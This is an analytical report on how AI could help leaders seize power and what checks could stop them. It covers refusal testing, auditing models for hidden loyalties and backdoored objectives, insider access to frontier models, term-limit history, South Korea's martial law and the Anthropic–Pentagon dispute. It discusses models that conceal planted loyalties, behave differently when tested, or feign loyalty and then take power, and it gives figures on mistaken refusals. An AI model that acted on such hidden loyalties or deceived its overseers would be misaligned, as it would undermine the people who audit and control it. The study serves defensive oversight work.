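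The hard case is a crisis in which two authorities both claim the law is on their side. South Korea's constitution allowed President Yoon to declare martial law in December 2024 but obliged him to lift it if a majority of the assembly demanded this. The assembly did not vote until about two and a half hours after his announcement, and the Constitutional Court did not rule until April. Suppose AI systems had guarded the assembly building that night, with orders from the president to keep everyone out. They might have accepted the legal basis for the declaration. But keeping legislators out would have prevented the vote that could end martial law, so a good constitutional lawyer would probably have told the systems to let the legislators in. The systems would have had to reach that conclusion within minutes, while the president's lawyers argued the opposite.

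A rule that the commander-in-chief decides what is legal would make a law-following system loyal to that one person. If the system decides for itself, its developer's training choices may determine the outcome of a constitutional crisis. In its 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI tells models to default to inaction when two root-level principles conflict. Inaction would have helped the assembly in Seoul, because Yoon needed the guards to act, but it would help a usurper whose troops were already moving and who needed the defenders to stand aside.

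Designers can reduce the problem by deciding in advance which acts a system should refuse while a dispute lasts. Keeping legislators out of their chamber, closing a court and cutting off a broadcaster all disable someone who could settle the dispute or inform the public about it. Air defence and ambulance dispatch don't, and both sides will usually want them to continue. A system that refuses only the disabling acts can carry on with everything else without deciding who is right. It would still make mistakes, such as refusing to help police clear a parliament that armed men had entered.

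### How to test whether a model would refuse

A specification describes how a developer wants a model to behave, so an assessor also needs evidence of how it does behave. The dice and tax experiments by Köbis and colleagues are weak evidence of this, since a model that will misreport a die roll may still refuse to plan the arrest of a judge. But they are a reason for caution about broad rules, because most of the models still cheated after general reminders about honesty.

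Forethought recommends that several independent groups test models in a very wide range of situations. A useful test would pair each improper request with a lawful one that closely resembles it. Testers might ask a model to draft an emergency decree that the legislature can revoke, and then one that the legislature can't revoke. If the model refuses both, it has probably reacted to the subject rather than to whether the decree can be revoked. The testers should give the same orders in the name of an ordinary user, a senior official and the developer itself, and should include the model versions that only staff can use.

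The number of trials also matters. A model that fails on average once in every 100 improper requests would still refuse all 300 requests in a test about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), so a perfect result can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 1 percent. At that rate, a leader who made 200 independent attempts would have about an 87 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). The test result is reassuring only if something else, such as an alert after the first few refusals, stops the leader from trying again.

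Copies of one model will probably respond alike to an order, unlike a group of people. In the earlier screening example, a leader who picked 20 employees at random had only a 12 percent chance of meeting no refusal. With 20 copies of a model that refuses 10 percent of unlawful orders, the chance of meeting no refusal to a particular order is close to 90 percent, and adding more copies barely changes it. The same uniformity protects an institution whose model is reliable, because a leader can't search among the copies for a more willing one.

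Some abuses would not look improper in any single request. Lobbying is legal, and people need to find flaws in a computer system to repair it as well as to attack it. Forethought therefore wants developers to record how people use their models and review the records for patterns, taking each user's job into account. An assessor could also test this review by spreading a harmless imitation of a forbidden project over several weeks and accounts, then checking whether the reviewers recognize that the requests are connected.

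Models may also behave better when they recognize a test. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI, in its October 2026 Spec, tells models to treat the side effects of their actions as real even when the task looks like a simulation. The instruction may help, but it depends on the same training that the test is meant to check. Testers can get better evidence by replaying real requests from the organization's logs with one detail changed.

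### How to look for a hidden loyalty

Refusal tests can't show whether a model has a secret loyalty, because a model that secretly serves one person may still refuse everyone else. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, reports that developers can already train such loyalties into test models, and that auditors missed some of these loyalties when they could only question the model. The paper also mentions a publicly deployed model that regularly consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions.

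Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, fits that description. In July 2025, users found it searching for Musk's opinions. xAI said the model had looked for the company's or Musk's views when users asked for its own, and that the company had changed the model's instructions. A preference like this can favour the owner even if nobody planted it. This one was easy to find because the searches appeared on users' screens.

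Auditors' access to a model makes a large difference to what they find. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and had four teams investigate it without being told what the objective was. Three teams found it, but the fourth, which could question the model but not examine its internal workings or training data, did not. The experiment was small, with four teams and one model, and the hidden objective was to exploit flaws in the scoring used during training, not to serve a person. Still, the result supports Forethought's recommendation that auditors see the model's internals, its training data and, ideally, the training code and its full history of changes.

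The ICML paper suggests that a secret loyalty may be easier to detect because it has a particular beneficiary. If auditors suspect that a model favours a company's founder, they can give it the same task on behalf of the founder, a rival and a stranger, and compare the results. This works best against a crude bias. A more carefully designed loyalty might appear only in rare situations, so auditors should also examine how the company made the model.

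An army that audits a model just before buying it may also be several generations too late to find a hidden loyalty. Suppose an audit has a 70 percent chance of finding one. Audits of three successive generations would together have a 97 percent chance (1 − 0.3³) if they failed independently. If all three used the same method, and a loyalty that evaded it once would evade it every time, the chance would stay at 70 percent. Auditors should therefore vary their methods. They should also record which earlier models wrote the code, produced the training data or graded the results for each new one, so that when they find a problem, they can tell which later models to suspect.

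Preventing someone from planting a loyalty in a model is likely to take less effort than detecting it later. Forethought wants security at AI companies to hold even against senior executives, and wants models that do AI research to refuse to help plant a loyalty or get around security. In practice, no one should be able to start a major model's training run alone, and a second person should compare what went into the run with what the company approved. If a chief executive asks for an exception, the assessor has a reason to investigate.

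*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* relies on other remedies, such as public scrutiny and market pressure, to deal with loyalties that aren't secret. This is too optimistic when the customer is a government whose leader asked for the loyalty. Voters may never see the specification for a military system, and no competitor can win the contract by offering a system that is less loyal to the leader.

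### When only insiders can use the strongest models

Companies usually test and use a model internally before they release it, so their staff have better AI than the public for a while. Forethought expects this gap to matter more as AI improves. Companies will probably keep the most dangerous capabilities, such as advanced hacking, from the public altogether, and safety and security concerns could make them wait longer to release the rest. Forethought noted in 2025 that no rule required companies to disclose publicly how capable their internal models were, so outsiders might not know how far behind they were.

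Withholding a dangerous model can protect the public from misuse, but it also gives the company's leaders an advantage over everyone who might check them. The size of that advantage depends on the length of the delay and the pace of AI progress. Suppose the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, and a company releases each model six months after its staff begin to use it. Insiders can then give AI tasks nearly three times as long as outsiders can (2^1.5 = 2.8). If the length doubled every month instead, the same delay would let insiders give AI tasks 64 times as long.

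Claude Mythos was an early case of such a decision. In April 2026 Anthropic judged the model too dangerous to release publicly because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Besides its own staff and a small number of customers, the company gave access to partners in Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google, Amazon's cloud business and JPMorgan Chase, so they could repair their systems before attackers had a similar model.

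Supporters see this as a useful precedent, since a coup that relied on hacking would be much harder if defenders had made repairs first. Critics object that a private company decided which organizations were important enough to protect, without agreed rules or accountability to voters. Both are right. The benefit also depends on how fast the defenders work, because a head start of several months does little to help an organization that needs years to make the repairs.

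In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. They also call for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. Competition helps prevent a single company from dominating. It does less to constrain a chief executive who can use a stronger model than the company's board, its regulator or most of its staff can, and two rival companies may both have such a chief executive.

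When a capability is too dangerous to release to the public, Forethought suggests sharing it with many people inside the company, with its auditors and oversight bodies, and with both the executive and the legislature. An audit office that can use the same model as the chief executive is more likely to understand how the chief executive is using it. Each additional user could also leak or misuse the model, so wider access suits planning and analysis better than weapons design. For the most dangerous capabilities, it may be enough for overseers to watch how insiders use them.

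An assessor should ask for the names of everyone who can use the strongest model, including any version without the usual restrictions, and how much computing power each of them can direct. The leader's use should be recorded in the same logs as everyone else's. The assessor should also ask when the regulator last tested the strongest internal model, because a test of the public model may cover a system that the company's leaders stopped using months ago.

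### Whether an AI should judge its orders

The main argument against giving AI systems grounds to refuse is that people may lose control of them. A model that can refuse a bad leader can also refuse a good one, or refuse to be corrected. OpenAI takes this risk seriously. *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) says that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal, and that the company wants its models to follow the chain of command rather than pursue that goal autonomously. The October Spec adds that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides what society should choose.

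Anthropic's answer is to let the model refuse orders but not resist being shut down or retrained. This removes much of the danger, because people can still correct a model that has refused wrongly. But if one model ran the payroll, the power grid and the border, a refusal across all of them would still be a form of power, and a mistaken refusal would happen everywhere at once.

Even an accurate model would make many mistaken refusals, because most orders are lawful. Suppose a ministry gives its systems 10,000 orders a year, of which 10 are unlawful, and the model judges 99 percent of each kind correctly. It would refuse about 10 unlawful orders and 100 lawful ones, so around nine in ten refusals would be mistakes. Officials would soon demand a way to override it. If the minister who gave the order can also override the refusal, the safeguard restrains everyone except the minister. A judge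 or an official from another body would take longer to decide on an override, but would have only two or three refusals a week to review.

A refusal may also accomplish little if nobody hears of it, because the leader can give the task to a person or to a model less likely to refuse. OpenAI's 2025 Spec rules out whistleblowing on the model's own initiative, and Anthropic takes much the same position for now. This is reasonable because a model may misread a situation or be fooled by forged evidence, and a false accusation to the police can do serious harm. An organization can instead have separate software copy every refusal of a specified kind to the outside overseers, so that the model doesn't choose whom to contact.

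The opposite danger is that a model that seems loyal may not be. A leader who has never seen a model disobey can't tell whether it would obey in a coup, just as Saddam couldn't be sure of an officer who had never had the chance to betray him. Overseers have the same problem with a model that has always seemed to respect the law. Forethought considers a case in which a leader attempts a coup with AI systems that only pretend to share his aims. If the coup succeeded, the systems might then take power from him.

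## Choose checks that a leader cannot remove alone

A leader who wants AI systems to follow unlawful orders will probably first try to change the rules that make them refuse. Forethought acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power. It expects government oversight and contract terms enforced by software to hold up better, because no leader can abolish them alone. An assessor has to work out before a crisis which safeguards would survive a leader's attempt to remove them.

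### Four tests for any check

*Can the leader abolish the check alone?* In the United States, the only rule specific to autonomous weapons is a Defense Department directive, and Forethought points out that the department could rescind it at any time. Repealing a statute would take an act of Congress. A leader can also remove a check by cutting its budget, replacing its members or moving the work outside its authority, so the assessor should look for those powers too.

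A check that relies on people can stop working if AI replaces them. For example, a pilot might refuse to fly troops into the capital, but an aircraft that doesn't need a pilot removes that check.

*Does it have its own information?* A court that hears about an act only from the leader's lawyers will usually hear too little.

How quickly a check needs to work depends on what it is meant to stop. A three-month review is fast enough to stop a leader from rewriting the constitution, but too slow to stop one who is sending troops to parliament.

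A check that fails one test may be worth keeping if another check covers the gap. For example, an audit office that takes a week to investigate an act is useful if someone else can suspend the act in the meantime. Even a check that passes all four tests may fail because the people who run it side with the leader, as judges often have when presidents wanted to stay in office.

### What stopped presidents who tried to overstay

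A term limit is one of the easiest constitutional rules to check, since anyone can count the years. In *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020) examined 234 cases in 106 countries since 2000 in which a president reached the end of their last permitted term. They found 60 attempts to evade the limit, none of which ignored the constitution outright, and 40 of them succeeded. Leaders who had first come to power in democratic elections made 46 of the attempts.

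| Main strategy | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Write a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 5 |
| Have the courts reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Install a successor whom the president can control | 6 | 2 |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 |

Colombia's constitutional court was the only court that stopped one of these presidents. In 2010 it kept Álvaro Uribe from running for a third term, four years after he had used an amendment to win a second. Niger's constitutional court ruled against President Mamadou Tandja in 2009, but he dissolved it and appointed another. Courts helped the president in 30 percent of the successful evasions.

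Popular resistance defeated most of the failed amendments. In Burkina Faso and Paraguay, protesters set fire to the legislature. In Zambia, President Frederick Chiluba abandoned an amendment the day before it was due to be introduced in parliament, because he realized it might lose. An amendment takes time and happens in public, so opponents can organize against it. But public involvement doesn't always restrain a leader. In Rwanda, 3.6 million people signed petitions to let Paul Kagame run again, and 98.9 percent of voters approved the change.

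The study may understate the effect of courts, because a president who expects to lose in court may never make an attempt. It may also overstate the effect of protest. Versteeg and colleagues considered whether there had been unrest when deciding if a proposal that never became formal counted as an attempt, so the study may omit some attempts that failed without unrest. They say this affects only a few cases.

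Dixon and Landau (2020), in *Constitutional End Games*, argue that presidents are more likely to obey a term limit that lets them return after a break than one that bars them for life. The break also gives other parties time to grow. By the same reasoning, a check on any leader may last longer if the leader gives up less by accepting it.

Baturo and Tolstrup (2023), in *Incumbent takeovers*, compiled a broader list of 495 occasions between 1918 and 2019 on which leaders expanded their power, whether by closing a parliament or avoiding a term limit. These were the work of 279 leaders in 132 countries, an average of 1.8 takeovers each, which fits Svolik's account of leaders who gain power in steps. But a list of takeovers can't show how often a check prevented one. *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival*, a draft study, also counts failures and finds that 86 of 106 self-coup attempts (81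 percent) between 1945 and 2020 succeeded. South Korea's president was one of the few who failed.

### South Korea's martial law, hour by hour

President Yoon Suk Yeol's attempt began before he declared martial law. Around October 2024, he had drones sent over Pyongyang, hoping North Korea would react and give him a pretext, according to the charges described in Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026).

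On the evening of 3 December, Yoon called 11 Cabinet members to his office. Several of them later testified that he announced his decision without asking for their views, according to *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (Kim, 2026). He called nine others too late or not at all. The Cabinet had a right to deliberate first, but it lacked the information and time to do so.

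Yoon announced martial law on television at about 10:30 pm, and armed soldiers and police blockaded the National Assembly. Lifting martial law required 151 votes, a majority of all 300 members. By about 1 am, 190 members had gotten past the blockade, some by climbing the fence, and all of them voted to end it. If the troops had kept out 40 more, the vote would have failed. The Cabinet formally lifted martial law at about 4:30 am.

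The members had time to get in partly because some officers were slow to obey. An operations officer at the Capital Defense Command testified that he repeatedly refused to let special forces helicopters enter the restricted airspace over Seoul because nobody would tell him the purpose of the flight. This delayed the operation by about 40 minutes. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, from the same command, testified that he received an order to drag legislators out and that he told reinforcements not to cross the bridge to the assembly. Yoon denied giving such an order. Other soldiers did obey, and some broke windows to enter the building. Forethought believes the refusals probably prevented a greater catastrophe, and the Constitutional Court credited the quick vote to both citizens who resisted and soldiers and police who carried out their orders halfheartedly.

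Removing Yoon took much longer. His party boycotted the first impeachment vote on 7 December, and it failed. A week later the assembly impeached him with 204 votes, four more than it needed. In early January presidential guards blocked investigators who came to arrest him. On 15 January most of the guards stood aside, and investigators arrested him. The Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025, and his rival Lee Jae Myung won the early election that followed.

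In February 2026 a court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for insurrection, and he appealed. In July the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence for bypassing Cabinet members, falsifying the proclamation and using his guards to resist arrest. On 4 December 2026 an appeals court reduced his sentence in the drone case from 30 years to 23. The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026) reports that Yoon's defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, also received 23 years and the head of military counterintelligence received 10.

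### Which of these checks automation would weaken

Of these checks, the officers' reluctance is the most vulnerable to automation. Software that cleared flights automatically would not have required a reason for the helicopters' flight unless someone had programmed it to. Robots would have crossed the bridge unless their instructions forbade it.

If the people enforcing the blockade had never hesitated, they could have kept out the 40 members whose absence would have changed the result. The assembly would still have had the legal power to end martial law, but its members had to reach the chamber to use it. A legislature can reduce this weakness by arranging in advance to meet elsewhere or to vote remotely over a network that the executive doesn't run.

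Courts depend less on the people a leader commands, at least until someone has to carry out a ruling. If machines that obeyed only Yoon had guarded his residence, his arrest in January might have failed, as the first attempt did. Any plan to automate a leader's guard should therefore give a court a way to order the guard to stand down.

Popular resistance did most to stop presidents who tried to overstay, and AI could weaken it. A government that doesn't need human police to clear the streets doesn't have to worry that they will refuse. It may also care less about strikes. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* argues that governments now have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because healthy and contented people work more and pay more tax. If AI companies provided most of the revenue, that reason would disappear. This would take far more automation than any country has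 today. Protesters could also use AI to organize, so popular resistance might not weaken.

### Contract terms and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can write limits into its contract that let it refuse certain uses of its product, much as a soldier can refuse an order. Anthropic tried this with the US defense department, which began using Claude in military operations in 2024, according to the court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic relaxed many of its terms for national security work but kept two prohibitions, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

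In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to require AI contracts to allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until the 27th to agree. Anthropic refused on the 26th. This timeline comes from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), a summary of the later court opinion.

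President Trump and Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and barred defense contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) lists these measures and calls the record behind them "slim". The legal blog Notice & Comment observes that Hegseth's department could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement but chose a rarely used law instead.

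The government relied on two statutes, which Anthropic (2026) distinguished in its brief, so the dispute went to two courts, which disagreed. A federal judge in California blocked one designation in March. In August she found that it was "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026) in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. The federal appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the other designation and upheld it in September by two votes to one. The Pentagon may therefore keep removing Claude from its systems, as Huamani (2026) explains in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree because it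 has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

So far the dispute suggests that a contract term is a weak check on a government. Anthropic could keep its prohibitions, but it could not keep the government as a customer. If another company with a comparable model will accept the government's terms, the government can switch suppliers and avoid the limit. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. If Anthropic is right, other suppliers have less reason to insist on limits.

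The refusal still had some effect. Replacing a supplier takes time, and the department allowed up to 180 days to remove Claude. The argument was also public, and Forethought thinks it has made Congress more willing to consider rules on autonomous weapons and surveillance.

A term restrains a customer much better if software enforces it, because the customer can't simply ignore it. But the judges in the majority treated this possibility as a danger, and generals do have good reason to worry about a weapon that may stop working because its maker disapproves. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing authorized functions. At the hearing in May, his colleague Neomi Rao called such a model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk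 Label*.

Another objection is democratic, since voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's directors. A company that writes its own limits can also drop them. Congress could answer both objections by putting the most important limits into law. Every supplier would then have to meet the same terms, so a president could not avoid them by changing suppliers. Forethought suggests attaching such rules to the annual defense and intelligence bills, which Congress has to pass anyway.

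### Approval by several people

Forethought also wants lawmakers to consider requiring several people to authorize the use of autonomous weapons, and preventing the weapons from working in certain places. Lawmakers would have to decide how many approvals to require.

Suppose each approver has a 30 percent chance of approving an unlawful order, roughly the rate at which people followed dishonest instructions in Köbis and colleagues' experiments. Suppose also that each is unreachable 5 percent of the time and would otherwise approve any lawful order.

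| Approvals required | Unlawful orders that go ahead | Lawful orders that stall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 30% | 5% |
| 3 of 3 | 2.7% | 14% |
| 3 of 5 | 16% | 0.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 3.1% | 2.3% |

Requiring approval from four of five people stops nearly as many unlawful orders as requiring it from three of three, and it stalls far fewer lawful ones. An organization can therefore make a strict rule less disruptive by appointing spare approvers.

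The figures hold only if the approvers decide independently, which they won't if the leader picked them all or if each relies on the same AI system for advice. Different bodies should choose the approvers, who also need a source of facts outside the leader's office. If an organization lets an AI assistant approve routine requests for them, it replaces the people the check depends on without changing the written rule.

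### Auditors, reporting laws and evaluators inside companies

A legislature's audit office can't block a military order, but the executive has trouble abolishing it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the US executive for Congress, and the president can't dismiss its head, who serves a 15-year term. Forethought wants the GAO to have more capacity to audit AI in national security. It also wants Congress to reopen the Office of Technology Assessment, which used to give Congress technical advice. Congress itself closed that office in 1995, so a president whose party controls both chambers might legally get rid of an auditor.

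Auditors will need AI to keep up with agencies that use it. They should have a model and computers that the executive can't switch off, because an auditor who borrows them from the audited agency could lose access during an investigation. The supplier also matters, because a model with a secret loyalty to its developer would be a poor choice for auditing that developer.

State laws now give outsiders some information about AI companies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). In 2028, Illinois will become the first state to require annual independent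 audits, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

The main strength of these rules is that a chief executive can't repeal a state law. But they work slowly, and a company could finish retraining a model before the report is due. The company also writes the report, and a retraining that the chief executive authorized might not count as an incident. Whistleblowers could report what the company doesn't, but only while enough employees can see what is happening. Illinois's annual audits depend less on employees, but they can miss anything that someone starts and finishes between audits.

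The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from members of Congress, would go further. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm others, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares it with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before the release of an advanced model, and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, which would set no binding federal safety standards. None of the three was law by early December 2026, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

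Evaluators inside a company could learn of a dangerous project long before a state regulator received a report. Requiring approval before release would do less to restrain a chief executive who wanted a model only for internal use. Liability for unintended actions also does not cover the central case, in which a model does exactly what a leader intended.

All three proposals would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can fire. The regulator could plausibly check a company's chief executive, but it would be a poor check on the president. It might restrain neither if the two cooperated. Congress could require the evaluators to send their findings to its own committees as well, and to report any instruction to stop an inspection.

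### How the checks compare

The table applies the four tests. Several answers differ between a president and a chief executive, because each has power over different people.

| Check | Can the leader abolish it alone? | Does it rely on people AI may replace? | Does it have its own information? | Can it act in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms on paper | A president can change supplier | Hardly | Little, if the supplier keeps no data | Rarely |
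| Contract terms enforced by software | A president can change supplier, but not overnight | Hardly | Yes, about requests the software handles | Yes |
| Approval by several people | No, if other bodies choose them and software enforces the rule | Yes | Only if someone outside the leader's office briefs them | Yes |
| Legislative auditors with their own AI | A president needs Congress | Partly | Yes, if they receive the logs directly | Only if someone else can pause the act |
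| State reporting and whistleblower laws | A chief executive can't | Yes, for whistleblowing | Mostly from the company and its staff | Not for fast acts |
| Evaluators inside companies (draft) | A chief executive can't, but a president might redirect them | Partly | Yes | Only if they can halt work |

No check in the table passes every test, but some work well together. Approvers can stop an act within minutes but may not know what they are approving, while auditors know more but can't stop anything. An organization could send the auditors' alerts directly to the approvers and have the software hold any flagged request until they decide. A leader would then have to defeat two bodies with different members and sources of information. The approvers would still be people, so the organization should fix their number in law and forbid anyone to delegate the decision to a machine.

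### Slower decisions and captured overseers

Waiting for a legislature to vote also gives an enemy time to attack. Forethought notes that a democracy's safeguards matter only if it survives foreign competition, and prefers measures that barely reduce what the government can do. Delay does much less harm in some decisions than in others. Changing who commands missile interceptors can nearly always wait for four signatures, even though intercepting a missile can't.

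The people who run a check may also come to serve those they oversee. An evaluator who spends years inside an AI company may adopt its staff's view of what is normal, or hope for a job there. Term limits for evaluators and a waiting period before they can join the company would reduce this risk, though evaluation teams would lose some experience.

Overseers can be too powerful as well as too weak. Government evaluators with full access to a company's strongest models would know how to use them, and a president who controlled the evaluators might gain the capabilities that oversight was supposed to keep from any one person. Officials who license model releases could use the licences to reward friendly companies. 80,000 Hours warns that badly executed plans could backfire and advises most people, for now, to keep the risk in mind rather than work on it directly. That caution is sensible for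 new agencies with broad powers, but it is a weaker reason to delay narrow measures, such as sending a copy of the logs to an existing audit office.

### Whether wider access to strong AI restrains leaders or arms attackers

People who worry about concentrated power often want more people to have capable AI. A legislature, newspaper or opposition party with a model as good as the president's could find a flaw in an emergency decree within minutes. 80,000 Hours suggests that if companies keep competing for customers, ordinary people will get steadily better models, which could even out differences in ability.

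The opposing worry is that the same models could help someone build a weapon or attack a power grid. A leader's misuse might be worse, but a leader is one person and a public release reaches millions. If one user in 100,000 wanted to cause a disaster, a model with 100 million users would reach about 1,000 such people. If only 200 auditors, judges and legislators had access, the chance that any of them wanted to cause a disaster would be about 0.2 percent at the same rate.

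Sharing dangerous capabilities with overseers, as Forethought suggests, avoids most of this risk, but a leader may be able to end 200 users' access with one order. The record on term limits also suggests that the public often restrains leaders, so a policy that equips only officials would leave out the group that has most often succeeded in doing so.

Releasing a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, gives people the kind of access that is hardest for a leader to remove, because nobody can take back the copies. But attackers can keep their copies too. Whether the benefit outweighs the risk depends on what the model can do and whether defenders can use it faster than attackers. A head start like Project Glasswing's can help defenders repair software, but software repairs can't protect people from a new pathogen, so a model that could design one would be far more dangerous to release.

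The most useful AI capabilities for restraining a leader are reading laws, analysing budgets, checking records and helping people communicate safely. Few of these help anyone build a weapon, so developers could release them widely while restricting hacking and weapons design, if they can separate the two groups. That is hard with a general-purpose model, which may learn both from the same training. Users may also find ways around the restrictions.

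Forethought reports that a recent US executive order gives parts of the government access to new frontier models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. That lead hardly matters if the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months, but if it doubled every month, officials could give AI tasks twice as long as anyone else could. Giving the audit office and the courts access on the same day as the executive would remove the executive's advantage over them without releasing the model to the public.

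## A worked assessment of an invented AI company

Larkfield is an invented AI developer with 1,500 staff. Its founder is its chief executive, holds 50.1 percent of the shareholder votes and sits on its seven-member board. Every number about Larkfield is illustrative, including the chance that someone refuses an order. The example can show which conclusions depend on a particular guess and which hold for a wide range of guesses.

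The assessor starts with five things the founder might do that a board or regulator would want to be able to stop: change the goals in the main model's training, give someone unrestricted access to the strongest model, alter the logs, redirect computing power to an unapproved project, or dismiss the internal auditor. Unrestricted access means access to a version without the usual safeguards, which Stix and colleagues call a "helpful-only" model.

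### Who has to cooperate

Changing the training goals currently takes 30 people besides the founder. Fourteen rewrite the training data and the rules for grading the model's answers, eight run the training, five test the new model and three release it. Larkfield's policy also requires approval from a nine-member safety committee, but the software will start a training run without that approval, so the count excludes the committee.

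Once AI does most of the engineering, three people are enough because they hold all the necessary permissions. The table gives the smallest group that could carry out each act, not counting the founder, who gives the order.

| Act | People needed today | After automation | Who is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change training goals | 30 | 3 | Head of research, infrastructure administrator, security administrator |
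| Grant unrestricted model access | 5 | 2 | Both administrators |
| Alter logs | 4 | 1 | Security administrator |
| Redirect computing power | 12 | 2 | Head of research, infrastructure administrator |
| Dismiss the internal auditor | 3 | 3 | Three other directors |

A company could reach the third column without anyone planning a power grab. Engineers cost far more than AI and may slow down work that AI could do alone, according to *The main impact from automated AI production concentration*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. Even if Larkfield kept all 1,500 employees, the count would fall once the founder no longer needed their cooperation.

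Automation doesn't change the last row, because dismissing the auditor takes a board vote. The founder has one of the seven votes and needs three more. But Larkfield's charter lets a majority of shareholder votes replace any director, so a founder who can wait for a shareholder meeting doesn't need the current directors.

### The odds that nobody refuses

If each of *n* people refuses independently with probability *p*, the chance that all of them comply is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The next table shows this chance for several group sizes.

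| Chance that each person refuses | 30 people | 12 people | 3 people | 1 person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 28% | 73% | 90% |
| 5% | 21% | 54% | 86% | 95% |
| 2% | 55% | 78% | 94% | 98% |

If each person has a 10 percent chance of refusing, automation raises the founder's chance of changing the training goals without a refusal from 4 to 73 percent, because only three people have to comply instead of 30. Screening staff for loyalty could achieve much of the same increase without automation. If it cut the refusal rate to 2 percent, all 30 people would comply 55 percent of the time. After automation, the founder hardly needs screening software, since three posts are few enough to fill with old friends.

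The assessor also has to check whether the same people appear in several rows. After automation, the same three people can perform all four technical acts, and the chance that all three comply is 73 percent. Adding up the rows without this check would give eight people and a 43 percent chance.

The 10 percent rate is a guess, and the evidence on obedience is consistent with very different rates. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) used a version of Stanley Milgram's experiment, in which an authority figure tells participants to give another person what they believe are electric shocks. When participants only had to check the other person's answers, 4 out of 40 refused to continue to 150 volts. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 versions of the original experiment, with 740 participants. About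 56 percent stopped before the maximum of 450 volts. At that rate, three people would all comply only 8 percent of the time. Neither figure applies directly to engineers, because editing a training file is much less vivid than hurting someone.

Refusing to do something doesn't always prevent it. Brookings' *Researchers united* notes that perhaps no single employee of an AI company can stop a release, and that others replace those who resign. Suppose 60 people at Larkfield could do the work and the founder needs any 30 of them. At a 10 percent refusal rate, about 54 would comply, so the founder would almost certainly find enough.

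Anyone who refuses could still warn the board or a regulator. The chance that at least one person refuses is 96 percent if the founder approaches 30 people, but 27 percent if the founder approaches three.

### How shared circumstances and fear change the odds

The formula assumes that each person decides independently, but Larkfield's engineers would all hear the same explanation from the same founder. Haslam and colleagues found that obedience depended on factors such as how legitimate and consistent the authority seemed, how far away it was, and whether other people pressed the participant to disobey. Many of these conditions would be the same for everyone at Larkfield.

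Suppose the order is equally likely to look routine or suspicious, and each person has a 1 percent chance of refusing if it looks routine and a 19 percent chance if it looks suspicious. The average refusal rate is still 10 percent, but the chance that all 30 comply is now (0.99³⁰ + 0.81³⁰)/2, or 37 percent, instead of 4 percent. For three people, the chance rises only from 73 to 75 percent. A large group therefore gives less protection than the simple formula implies. Larkfield could recover some of that protection by having someone outside the founder's office write a full description of each proposed change, so that an improper order is less likely to look routine.

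Fear lowers the refusal rate directly. If half of the people who would otherwise refuse comply because they might lose their jobs, the rate falls from 10 to 5 percent, and the chance that all 30 comply is 21 percent.

An open refusal can have the opposite effect by encouraging others to refuse, which can make replacements harder to find. It doesn't affect the chance that nobody refuses, because that is already zero once one person has refused.

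### Why thirty copies of a model are not thirty people

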